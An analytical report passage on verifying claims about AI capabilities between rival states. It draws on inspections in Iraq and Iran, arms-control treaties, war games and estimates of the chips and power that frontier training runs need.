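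### Clean inspections and an invasion: Iraq, 2003

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away and made hundreds of visits. In early March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons had found no stockpiles either, but they could not account for materials that Iraq claimed to have destroyed in 1991, often without keeping proper records. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

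American leaders gave more weight to the gaps in the records than to the visits that found no violations. Before the inspectors returned, Vice President Dick Cheney had argued that their work would provide no assurance of Iraqi compliance and might give false comfort. A government that believes this learns almost nothing from a clean report, like the most suspicious laggard in the bargaining example.

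American search teams later spent more than a year in Iraq and found neither stockpiles of banned weapons nor an active nuclear programme. Their final report concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. A leading AI state could have the same motive for staying vague about its capabilities, hoping to deter one rival even if this frightened another. Historians still argue about how much fear of these weapons drove the invasion, since parts of the American government also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. If those reasons were decisive, no inspection result could have prevented the war.

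### From inspection to bombing: Iran, 2015–2026

Inspections in Iran succeeded but did not reassure the United States. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its enriched uranium and unusually thorough inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018. President Trump objected that important limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also distrusted Iran's account of its past nuclear work. Even perfect inspections of the declared sites would not have resolved his objections to the agreement's expiring limits and narrow scope.

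Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and restricted inspections in 2021. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA last estimated Iran's most sensitive stock at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. This uranium was enriched to about 60 percent, a short technical step from the level that bombs normally require, and would have been enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Governments therefore knew a good deal about Iran's material but disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In March 2025 the head of American intelligence told Congress that it had not.

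On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined the 12-day campaign. Israeli leaders said they were removing an imminent threat, but the public evidence fits a preventive attack better than a pre-emptive one, since Iran had a large capability and had not visibly begun to use it. Distrust of Iran's intentions mattered more than doubt about the size of its enriched uranium stock.

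The attack left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have never inspected an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and inspectors were shut out of every bombed site. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. EconoTimes reports that by September the IAEA could no longer establish the size, composition or location of the stockpile.

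In November 2026 the two sides still disagreed about who was to blame for the break in monitoring. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, called access Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that this blamed the victim for a break the attackers had caused (Press TV, Iranian state media, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

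Iran has also given security reasons for restricting inspections. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), it cited the danger to its sites and an American reward for information about its nuclear work. The IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. An AI leader whose data centres had been bombed by a rival would probably restrict inspections too, because the inspectors' records could help the rival plan its next attack. Attacking AI facilities could therefore leave the laggard with much less information about the leader.

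### What the statistics add

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tested these patterns on a larger set of cases in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected all the instances they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. Earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policies each made such an instance more likely.

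The estimate for violent conflict is 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.9 and 4.8. Earlier fighting clearly raised the risk, but it is uncertain by how much. A 2020 rerun of the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code produced the same numbers, which confirms the calculation but does not test how the cases were chosen and coded.

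Their most worrying result is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation appeared to hold states back. This fits badly with several individual cases. Fuhrmann himself reports that American officials thought bombing China or North Korea too costly, that India feared condemnation over Kahuta, and that President George W. Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". One possible explanation is that the data also include attacks that governments only considered, so a state that abandoned a planned raid for fear of the consequences would still count as willing to attack.

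The larger problem in applying these findings to the United States and China is that the sample covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and both countries have them. It therefore cannot show whether a nuclear arsenal would deter an attack on AI facilities. The two countries do share some of the risk factors, since they fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and their foreign policies diverge sharply. The statistical pattern also concerns attacks on autocracies that acquire weapons, whereas the AI leader is a democracy, so China would find it easier to see itself as a possible target than as an attacker.

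In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran. They considered an attack less likely than press coverage implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria were then the only two peacetime strikes since 1941, and both had followed several wars. Their forecast looks poor after Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but their theory holds up better, because Israel and Iran had already exchanged direct missile and air strikes in 2024.

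They also predicted that bombing would achieve less in Iran than in Iraq or Syria, because Iran had scattered its facilities and might have secret ones. The IAEA's ignorance about the stockpile supports that prediction, although the bombing did far more damage to Iran's known enrichment plants than any earlier raid could have done.

The data set also leaves out violence against people. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. Such attacks cost less than an air campaign and are easier to deny. A state that feared a rival's AI could attack its researchers in the same way, especially if it believed that a few hundred of them mattered more than any building.

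### War games about AI rivals

War games let researchers watch people respond to a situation that has not happened. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. In most published accounts of this series, the players take American roles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes a version about a robot insurgency in which participants play the Principals Committee, the cabinet members who advise the president on security.

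Two Moonshots is the exercise that comes closest to the fear of a rival's AI lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises the game after six runs. In the first turn, players receive intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government help. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players recommend a course of action to the president.

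The players' recommendations depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's dangers to humanity favoured steps to slow China or speed up the United States. Players more concerned about safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players often also wanted more investment, looser energy rules or access to classified data for American laboratories.

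Better information could have narrowed many of these disagreements. The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built what it described. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an early lead would last. This supports the argument that evidence about capabilities could change policy.

The players in all six runs represented the American side, so the runs cannot show how China would respond. They also cannot be used to estimate the probability of an attack, because all the players started from the same alarming intelligence and no comparison group received a calmer report or an offer of inspections. Girven, who also works on the exercises at RAND, describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

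In other games, teams compete against each other. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competing governments and companies. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers took part. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator responded by raising the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Over repeated sessions, the game's facilitators have seen teams reach international agreements that later came under strain, and have found that disrupting chip supplies slowed AI development without stopping it. The facilitators set many of the odds themselves, so the link between export controls and an invasion reflects the moderator's judgement rather than the players' decisions.

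AI can now stand in for the rival's leaders in war games. In the exercise behind CSIS's *Red Kraken*, held in July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. A game with real legislators is more informative about American politics than one with students would be. The agent can produce plausible Chinese moves, but its choices reflect its training and instructions, so they are not independent evidence of what China's leaders would do.

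In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis exercise he helped organise, in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One exercise cannot show how often this happens, but it is enough to undermine the assumption in many signalling models that both sides agree on what a signal means. For instance, a leader that moved AI systems out of its command network to reassure its rival could appear to be protecting the systems before an attack.

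### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

How much a public promise constrains a leader depends on the consequences of breaking it. Political scientists have tried to measure these consequences with survey experiments, which randomly give people different versions of a story and compare their answers. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) reports one such experiment, conducted with 1,515 American adults in May 2024.

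The participants read that, amid tension in East Asia, either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. The build-up was the same in both versions, so any difference in the ratings had to come from the broken promise.

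A broken promise damaged the credibility of China, a rival, more than that of Japan, an American ally. Learning that China had broken an earlier promise lowered its average rating by 0.40 points and cut the share of people who would probably believe it by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and its share of believers fell by 5 percentage points, a drop too small to rule out chance.

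The damage was limited on Takei's other questions, which covered support for the country's new policy, willingness to work with its government, and trust in its government and citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a clear loss, and none showed that China suffered more than Japan. People who believed a country less were still willing to cooperate with it where interests overlapped. A government that broke an assurance might therefore lose some credibility without losing its trade or diplomatic partners.

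The difference between rivals and allies is a problem for an American promise about AI. If allied publics react to the United States as Takei's American respondents did to Japan, they would forgive a broken promise more easily than Chinese citizens would. Trust would then fall most in China, the country that the United States had just gained the power to ignore. Takei's study had no Chinese or European participants, and they might respond differently.

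Whether voters would punish their own leaders is less settled. Takei cites two experiments, one on Americans' views of a president, in which participants disapproved of leaders who broke a commitment to stay out of a conflict or keep the peace. Takei and Paolino later failed to replicate one of these results, so Patell and Guest's doubts about American voters may be justified. None of these experiments tested a promise whose violation brought a decisive military advantage. They also recorded people's responses to imaginary events, whereas a president deciding whether to use such an advantage would have to weigh how voters would act after its use had succeeded.

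## The arms-control record: what inspectors could count and what they missed

A government may face few consequences for breaking a promise, so a state that fears its rival will want to check the rival's forces for itself. Negotiators have tried to arrange such checks for about a century and have usually failed. Political disputes caused many of these failures. Two theories attribute much of the rest to the weapons themselves: how much an inspector has to see to verify them, and what else the inspector would learn in the process.

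### Why agreements are rare

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output. Two rivals that cut their forces together could keep the same balance of power and save much of what they spend, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which a state can ease by letting its rival inspect its forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness that reassures a rival can also make the inspected state less secure.

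In one model of arms control, one state may arm and the other watches. Under a closed deal, the watching state relies on its own satellites and spies. Under an open deal, the arming state also admits inspectors or hands over data. Both kinds of deal must meet a transparency requirement, meaning the watching state must be likely enough to notice cheating that the arming state is better off complying.

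Suppose a banned weapon would be worth 6 to a state that built it. The state loses 0.1 for each year of secret work, each year has a one in ten chance of success, and gains next year count for 0.9 of gains now. A year of cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 = 0.44. Suppose also that keeping the deal saves the two states 1 in total, and that the watcher gives all of it to the arming state as a reward. The arming state loses the reward if the weapon works or if the watcher notices the attempt. If the watcher notices with probability τ (tau), the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ). The arming state therefore keeps the deal if τ is at least 43 percent. If the weapon were worth 8, τ would have to be at least 65 percent.

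An open deal must also keep inspections from revealing so much about the inspected state's bases, stocks and weak points that the watcher would be better off attacking or out-arming it. If verifying compliance requires more access than this allows, the two governments cannot make a deal even if both want one.

One of their results is that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, however great the military advantage from the weapon and however slowly the rival could respond. The rival would learn of cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal. This assumes that the watcher gets reports often enough for little arming to succeed between them. In the example, if a year's work had one chance in five of success instead of one in ten, the required τ would exceed 100 percent, and even perfect yearly inspections would fail. With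 reports every six months, the watcher would need to catch just over half of the cheating in each period. A leader whose AI was speeding up its own development would have to report much more often than every six months.

British and Iraqi behaviour shows why states limit how much inspection they accept. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which Britain could tolerate only while other countries did not know. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors at his palaces and at the security office that guarded his life and had also hidden his weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The American search teams later concluded that he had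 wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman, following the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, also dispute that conclusion, saying that no evidence supports it and a good deal contradicts it.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. One factor is how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military form from its civilian form, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how integrated the technology is, meaning how widely armed forces and businesses use it, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would see. The paper sorts 24 weapon technologies by these two measures, and its table has 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

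| Kind of technology | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreements with varied kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, combat aircraft, tanks | Many agreements, with no inspections or limited ones |
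| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber-weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Satellites entered it in the 1970s, once the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove the shuttle harmless without exposing other secrets.

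The pattern is clear, but Vaynman and Volpe sorted the cases themselves, and some categories contain few cases. They also left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors. When they place AI in the dead zone, they extend the theory beyond the cases they tested.

### Missile silos and what satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with inspectors at missile and space-launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had doubts, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about American warheads. In 1972 the two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements, known as SALT I, which did not provide for inspectors. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. Each side promised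 not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as reconnaissance satellites.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe credit the visible difference between missiles, which by then stood in underground silos at remote sites, and civilian space rockets, which still flew from large, well-known launch pads. Both explanations are probably right, since analysts can count weapons in a photograph only if they look different from civilian equipment. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked similarly. A battleship took years to build in the open, so the Admiralty expected to hear of a new one without sending inspectors.

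Negotiators chose to limit launchers because they could count silos by satellite but not missiles in storage. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries then put several warheads on many of their missiles. A count of AI chips would have a similar gap, because it would not show how much capability a developer gets from each chip.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

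Satellites could not keep track of the Soviet SS-20, a truck-mounted medium-range missile that could move at night. The Reagan administration first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a treaty came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would also be able to visit factories that made stealth aircraft and radar, and decided they could not accept the proposal.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a narrower method. At the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, American inspectors stayed outside the gate and X-rayed departing missiles. The factory also made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. The X-rays showed enough of a missile's dimensions to tell the two apart without revealing the SS-25's other details. Soviet leaders had also come to see inspection as less dangerous, after concluding that their generals wanted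 to hide disorder and waste more than military strength.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, and inspections ended on schedule ten years later. Coe and Vaynman note that American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. By then no inspectors had visited for 18 years, so the two governments had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

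New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side gave the other a full account of its forces. Each also sent a notice whenever it moved or changed a weapon, and the two exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they made 328 altogether. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted the objects on its nose, which the hosts could cover to hide their shape. The count checked the number declared for that missile without revealing the warheads' design. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons.

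This system ended for political reasons, although neither side had shown that the other was exceeding the limits. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its part in New START's transparency measures (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no agreed limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*).

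Moscow offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). By late September, talks on a replacement had not begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, the leaders of all three countries agreed in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

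Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve, so no agreement with them can mean much. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that both sides must be open to a deal before the design of inspections matters. The end of New START supports the milder point. Its inspections worked for nine years between hostile governments, but they could not keep either government in the treaty.

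### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect tests in the air or the sea, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The two sides argued for years about how many visits to allow.

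| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| February 1963 | 7 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years | Hints that even 2 or 3 might be withdrawn |
| July 1963 | Ready to leave out underground tests | None |

The first and third rows come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, and the second from Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already offered two to four visits in a conversation without an interpreter. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten. The April offer comes from a newspaper report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

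The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Khrushchev often said more than three visits a year would be "tantamount to spying". Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors travelled to a site. The Soviet Union also proposed three automatic seismic stations on its territory, but Kennedy objected that they lay outside the main earthquake zones, where most of the ambiguous tremors would occur.

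No seismological calculation showed that three visits were too few or that seven were enough. American officials said that underground tests below five kilotons could escape detection. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that critics had replied that seismology had improved so much that the demand for inspections no longer looked justified. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could check without entering one another's territory, but they continued testing underground.

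### Fermenters and uranium

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectors. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or anthrax, and a small laboratory can hold enough microbes to start a weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer.

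Outsiders had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts toured four Soviet sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for medical work, but their hosts denied that it had anything to do with weapons.

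Even after discovering an enormous Soviet violation that endangered it, the United States chose not to press for regular inspections under the convention. It mainly wanted to protect its own biodefence laboratories, according to a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement on inspections that other governments had spent years negotiating.

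Civilian and military nuclear programmes are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But unlike biotechnology, nuclear technology has few uses, and an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this explains why so many states accepted IAEA inspections. The inspectors aim to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within about a month.

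Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked the materials and sites that a government had declared. Its inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was doing some of its secret enrichment work in other buildings at the same centre, and inspectors discovered this only after the Gulf War.

The IAEA responded by taking dust samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that more than 140 states have brought into force. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including mines and research, and admit inspectors to other locations at short notice. These powers help inspectors find undeclared sites, which are also the main gap in any count of AI chips. They still depend on the state's consent, as Iran showed when it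 restricted inspections in 2021.

West Germany is the clearest example of verification reassuring a rival that might otherwise attack. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But Vaynman and Volpe report that the officials also saw how inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The example fits AI imperfectly, because West Germany was agreeing not to build a weapon that its rival already had, and American nuclear weapons protected it.

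### Checking a warhead without seeing it

If future treaties limit warheads in storage, an inspector will need to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear weapon. A detector could measure its radiation, but the full measurements would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier. Inside a closed box, a computer compares the measurements with agreed values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, then shows the inspector a green or red light and deletes the data.

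The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on information barriers, devices meant to answer a narrow question about a secret object without revealing its secrets. Britain and Norway tested prototypes from 2007. Both sides have to trust the same device. The host fears that the inspector has altered it to record secrets, while the inspector fears that the host has altered it to show a green light every time. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose some to take apart and others to use. Inspectors have been able to answer such questions in trials, but no arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm warheads, and governments have not used one where a state would gain by cheating.

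### Where frontier computing belongs

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that the computers that train frontier models fall between silos and fermenters (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). A large training cluster resembles a silo in some ways, since it fills buildings, draws a great deal of power and depends on a few suppliers. Like a fermenter, it looks the same from outside whether its work is civilian or military. Inspectors might examine its network traffic and workload to find out which, but they would then also learn how one of the country's most valuable industries operates.

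Inspectors could try to account for every chip, much as they could for every kilogram of uranium. But uranium enrichment has two main purposes, power and bombs, while chips can do almost any kind of work. Counting chips should therefore raise fewer objections than inspecting what they are used for.

Negotiators could avoid some of the problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, so that inspectors would not need to tell a civilian lorry from an army transport. No government would have accepted the economic cost. A cap on AI training could be similarly expensive, but requiring developers only to declare large runs would cost much less.

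### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley examines a rule under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Laboratories and data-centre owners would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical body would compare them with chip inventories and request a visit if something looked wrong. The rule would aim to spare both countries from surprises without requiring either to stop developing AI.

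He argues that better monitoring could still work against the agreement. Software that finds an undeclared training run in the records can also find secrets there. A series of harmless-looking reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chip supply is. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with much better AI. Fearing this, the inspected state would hand over less data, which would leave its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Algorithms would also keep changing, so a run below the limit might eventually produce a model the limit was meant to catch.

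Domestic politics can push the process further. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a scholar of nuclear verification, who argues that no instrument can determine how much verification is "adequate". Scientists can estimate how often a sensor misses a violation, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible but hard to do in secret, and supporters and opponents chose different assumptions about how hard. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement was impossible to verify.

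Coe and Vaynman, responding to an earlier version of Gallagher's argument, think domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe. If inspections revealed only what they were meant to check, a government could satisfy its most suspicious critics by agreeing to as many as they wanted. The test-ban talks support both views. Khrushchev feared that each extra visit would allow more spying, but that does not explain why the minimum number of inspections Washington would accept fell from 20 to 7 in two and a half years.

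Daley argues that his circle could happen but does not show that it has happened in any negotiation. The INF Treaty is a counterexample, because the X-ray device gave American inspectors more certainty while revealing less of the other information that Soviet officials wanted to protect. New technology makes agreement harder when it mainly helps a rival draw conclusions from the data, and easier when it lets an inspector ask a narrower question.

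Daley's remedies try to push technology in the second direction. The first, "filterability," means that inspectors' tools should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the tools collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a hostile government. Daley also wants independent teams to test possible ways of cheating before a crisis, under agreed rules, and to publish how uncertain their results are, so that critics could check a supposed loophole against evidence.

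Daley also proposes that American and Chinese experts test monitoring tools together before their governments take fixed positions. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests, and its methods later became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That took two decades, so he suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning unofficially. Monitors would also have to report during training, because it would be too late once a rival had finished and copied a model. The agreement would need graduated penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

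These remedies would work only if both governments wanted an agreement. Daley concedes that a leader expecting a decisive and lasting advantage would have no reason to warn its rival. His proposal therefore suits a contest in which neither side is confident of pulling far ahead. The leader would probably refuse to join in the case its rival fears most.

### An AI cartel

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest a way around the dead zone. They think treaties to limit AI itself will fail, so they propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. They see a hopeful precedent in missiles. American and Soviet planners put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which happened to make them easy to distinguish from space rockets. Governments could deliberately make a similar choice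 for AI.

The cartel might require military systems to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or separate networks, and explain their decisions in a way people can check. Members would audit one another and sell military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, works in a similar way. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join because governments are large customers and companies fear being left out. American chemical firms supported inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

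If armed forces did their AI work in separate data centres, inspectors could visit civilian ones without learning military secrets, so governments might allow more access to them. The state that is behind in AI would still need some way to check the military sites.

A mark, however, identifies only the systems whose owners chose to apply it. A state that wanted to cheat would leave it off and run its weapons software in an ordinary commercial data centre, so inspectors would again have to search for an unmarked system among millions of legitimate uses. Separate military data centres would also be easier for an enemy to identify and bomb. Armed forces currently buy models from commercial developers because those models are the best available, and a separate military version would probably cost more and lag behind.

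Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel can work only if the first state to build AGI does not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its rivals. Any secret lead must also be short, cheating must bring only limited gains, and the rules must not expose companies' valuable secrets. They think these conditions are likely to hold because they expect major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time and breakthroughs to become public quickly. Both expectations look weaker if a leader's AI speeds up its research and its laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves. A lagging state that fears a decisive military advantage doubts that these conditions hold.

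In a 2023 paper, Vaynman and Volpe also suggested regulating how states use technologies in the dead zone instead of whether they possess them. A rule against interfering with nuclear command networks, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. They acknowledge that the victim of a violation could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a limited cyber-attack, but a lagging state could not rely on such a rule against an attack that destroyed its ability to retaliate.

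## Engineering: counting chips and data centres

The compute claim is the easiest of the four to check, because it concerns physical objects. The leader would declare its chips, and inspectors would look for any it had left out. Their success would depend mostly on how many chips a worrying project needs. Several hundred thousand chips draw as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes, while a few thousand fit inside one ordinary commercial building.

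### Why counting is possible

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply that memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips below the 14-nanometre class in 2023. An inspector with access to these sites would know roughly how many chips existed before trying to locate them.

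The chips also use a lot of power. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the work that one Nvidia H100 chip can do. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the rated power of an H100 at about 1.28 kilowatts, including its share of the server but not the cooling. That is slightly more than the 1.2 kilowatts a typical American household uses on average. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment, which usually sits outside the building where a satellite can photograph it.

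### How big a training run would be

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^27 FLOP of training in 90 days. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Parshall assumes that training achieves about 40 percent of a chip's rated speed. That leaves roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320,000 chips.

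With efficient cooling, each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, and the whole run draws about 450 megawatts. The table repeats the calculation for smaller runs. Its last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of how cooling equipment changes with the size of a site.

| Training run | H100 chips for 90 days | Power | What a satellite would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | A large campus |
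| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers, unusual on a building of that size |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | Little or nothing distinctive |

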